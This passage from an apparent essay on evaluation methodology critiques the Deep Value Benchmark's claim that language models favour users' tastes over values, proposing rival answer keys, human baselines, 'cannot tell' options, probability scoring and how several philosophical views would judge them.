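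Two inferences can match on all five points and still fail when combined. Reynolds imagines lawyers who review memos written by AI systems. Suppose a high-scoring system makes 10 errors in 100 memos, a low-scoring system makes 30, and the lawyers catch 36 of the 40, or 90 per cent. If that rate held for each system, 1 error would remain from the high-scoring system and 3 from the low-scoring one. But the high-scoring system's errors may be harder to spot. If the lawyers caught only 6 of its 10 errors and all 30 of the low-scoring system's, 4 errors would remain from the high-scoring system and none from the low-scoring one.

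The human studies behind the Deep Value Benchmark don't cover the case that the benchmark scores, in which a user's value and taste favor different assistants. One study showed that people can tell values from tastes. Another showed that people who know a user's preferred value expect the user to choose by it. Together, these results don't establish that a good predictor goes by the value when the two conflict, because participants in the second study knew only the user's preferred value and had no conflicting taste to weigh against it.

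Reynolds marks each empirical inference as supported, defeated or unresolved. An audit that uses these labels for the inferences from the benchmark's data to its practical lesson might look like this.

| From | To | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded answers | Further answers by the same models to prompts written in the same way | Supported by a large sample |
| The models' lean towards taste | The models think that the user goes by taste | Unresolved, because the values may have been harder to recognise |
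| The models think that the user goes by taste | The models misjudge users | Unresolved, because no real user has made the choices |
| The models misjudge users | Products built on the models will serve people badly | Unresolved, because a product may ask questions or see less confounded evidence |
| Evidence about products | Developers should train models to favour values | Also needs a value judgement |

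### Building a key that a sceptic could accept

To better test value against style, an evaluator should first say whose rule is the target. The goal might be to predict what users will choose, to act on what they would endorse after reflection, or to follow a developer's policy. These goals can require different answers to the same question, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing any results.

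The evaluator needs evidence for the key beyond their own labels. If the goal is prediction, the evaluator can ask real people whose past choices were confounded to choose from swapped pairs. If 130 out of 200 take the option with their preferred value, the share among similar users is probably between 58 and 72 per cent. If the goal is to act on what users endorse, the evaluator can explain the conflict to them and ask which feature they would want an assistant to follow. If the key is based on a developer's policy, the evaluator can cite a document to prove that the policy exists, but needs an argument to show that it is a good one. The people the policy affects should be able to dispute it.

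Next, the evaluator needs a human baseline, in which people see the same records, swapped pairs and answer options as the models. With 200 independent answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and it is larger if a few people supply most of the answers. The baseline shows only whether the models answer differently from people, which doesn't settle whether their answers are wrong.

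People and models should both be able to answer "cannot tell". LaCroix and Luccioni complained in 2022 that classification programs generally lacked an "I don't know" option, which made it harder to compare them with people. A model could exploit this option by always choosing it, so the evaluator should include some records with separating cases, in which the user has already chosen the value over the taste several times, or the taste over the value. A good learner would answer "cannot tell" for the confounded records and predict by value or taste for the others, depending on which the user had chosen. If a model predicts by value for a user who has repeatedly given up the value to get the taste, nearly everyone will agree that it is mistaken.

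Asking for probabilities would be better still, because they can be scored in a way that rewards a model for giving less confident forecasts when the evidence is weak. Suppose half of the users go by value, and the penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability that the user goes by value and the outcome (1 if the user does and 0 if not). A model that always predicts 0.9 has an average penalty of (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 0.41, while one that always predicts 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25.

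The evaluator should also include checks that give the model nothing to learn from. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations, lists "negative controls", changes that should not improve performance. For this benchmark, a run with no earlier choices in the prompt would be a negative control.

Then the evaluator should report results under rival answer keys. The table does this for the benchmark's overall score of 0.30, using two invented figures for how real users might choose.

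| Answer key | Share of answers that count as correct |
|---|---|
| The user's value | 0.30 |
| The user's taste | 0.70 |
| Users' own choices, if 65 per cent go by value | 0.44 |
| Users' own choices, if 35 per cent go by value | 0.56 |
| "Cannot tell" | 0, because the models could not give this answer |

The third figure is 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.35, which assumes that users are no more likely to go by value on the questions the models answered by value than on the other questions. The same answers look poor or fairly good depending on how often users go by value, which nobody has measured.

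If someone will use the score to make a decision, the evaluator should fix the pass mark in advance. Reynolds gives a constructed example of a law firm that will accept an AI system's memos only if it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent are defective after review. One defective memo in 200 is good enough, two are inconclusive, and 18 rule the system out for that kind of work. The firm chooses both percentages and has to justify them by the consequences and costs of the policies open to it.

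Last, an evaluator should claim no more than the evidence supports. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence about a model, its responses, its interactions with users and its deployment in a workplace. It gives the hypothetical example of two medical products that use the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history and allergies. Testing the model's single responses can't distinguish the two products. The Deep Value Benchmark has the same limit because it doesn't let an assistant ask the user about the conflict.

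### The headline claim, rewritten

The abstract of the benchmark paper states that "All models generalize deep values less than chance." A version that meets these requirements, as far as the existing data allow, would be longer:

Nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 read up to 40 choices by a fictional user, who always chose the option that had both a preferred value and a preferred taste. The models then had to predict the user's choice between two new AI assistants, one with the preferred value and the other with the preferred taste. They predicted that the user would follow the taste about 70 per cent of the time. The earlier choices did not show which the user would follow, and we have not tested people on the same questions. We would rather an assistant assumed the value in such cases, but the models' result is a shortcoming only for readers who share that preference.

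The sentence stating the researchers' preference needs supporting reasons, such as the harm an assistant might do by overlooking a moral concern. Researchers without that preference should leave out the last two sentences, and the finding about the models will still be interesting.

### What the five views would accept

Relativists would welcome the rival keys and the narrow claim, but they would deny that a survey makes one key correct for every learner, because someone has to decide which users are comparable. A follower of Goodman might give the human baseline more authority than it has here. If correct prediction means conforming to a community's settled practice, evidence of how people predict helps establish what is correct. But the baseline would have to show that such a practice exists, and people who split evenly over the swapped pairs wouldn't have one.

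A realist would justify the answer key mainly with the survey of users and rely much less on the baseline, since everyone could be wrong about what moves these users, just as they could about a crystal. Realists could accept rival keys while the facts are unknown but would expect to discard most of them later. They might also resist giving full credit for "cannot tell". On Norton's account, the facts about users can make an inference good even when the learner doesn't know them, although the learner would then be right without being able to say why.

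An evaluator who thinks the simplest generalization is correct could skip the survey and work out the answer key from the record. This evaluator would still have to declare the language in which simplicity is measured, and should report whether the key changes in other reasonable languages. "Cannot tell" would be the right answer only when the rules are equally simple, or when the learner follows Schulte and Kelly's advice, which permits suspending judgement.

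If the person's intention fixes the correct generalization, an evaluator must say whose rule is the target, and a key that ignores that person's aim is wrong. This view is hard to apply to the existing benchmark because a fictional user has only the intentions its authors give it. The authors could write into the story that the user really cares about avoiding harm, which would make the value key right by stipulation. But a model that was shown only the confounded choices couldn't be blamed for missing it.

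Those who think that values and the consequences of error must decide between generalizations could accept every step, but would want to score models with a table of losses instead of the share of correct answers. They think overlooking a serious moral concern and sending one update too many shouldn't count as equal mistakes, and "cannot tell" should be assigned the loss from whatever the assistant does next. They could defend the value key without a survey if the evaluator presents it as a policy for acting under uncertainty, but they couldn't use it to show that a model had misread the user.
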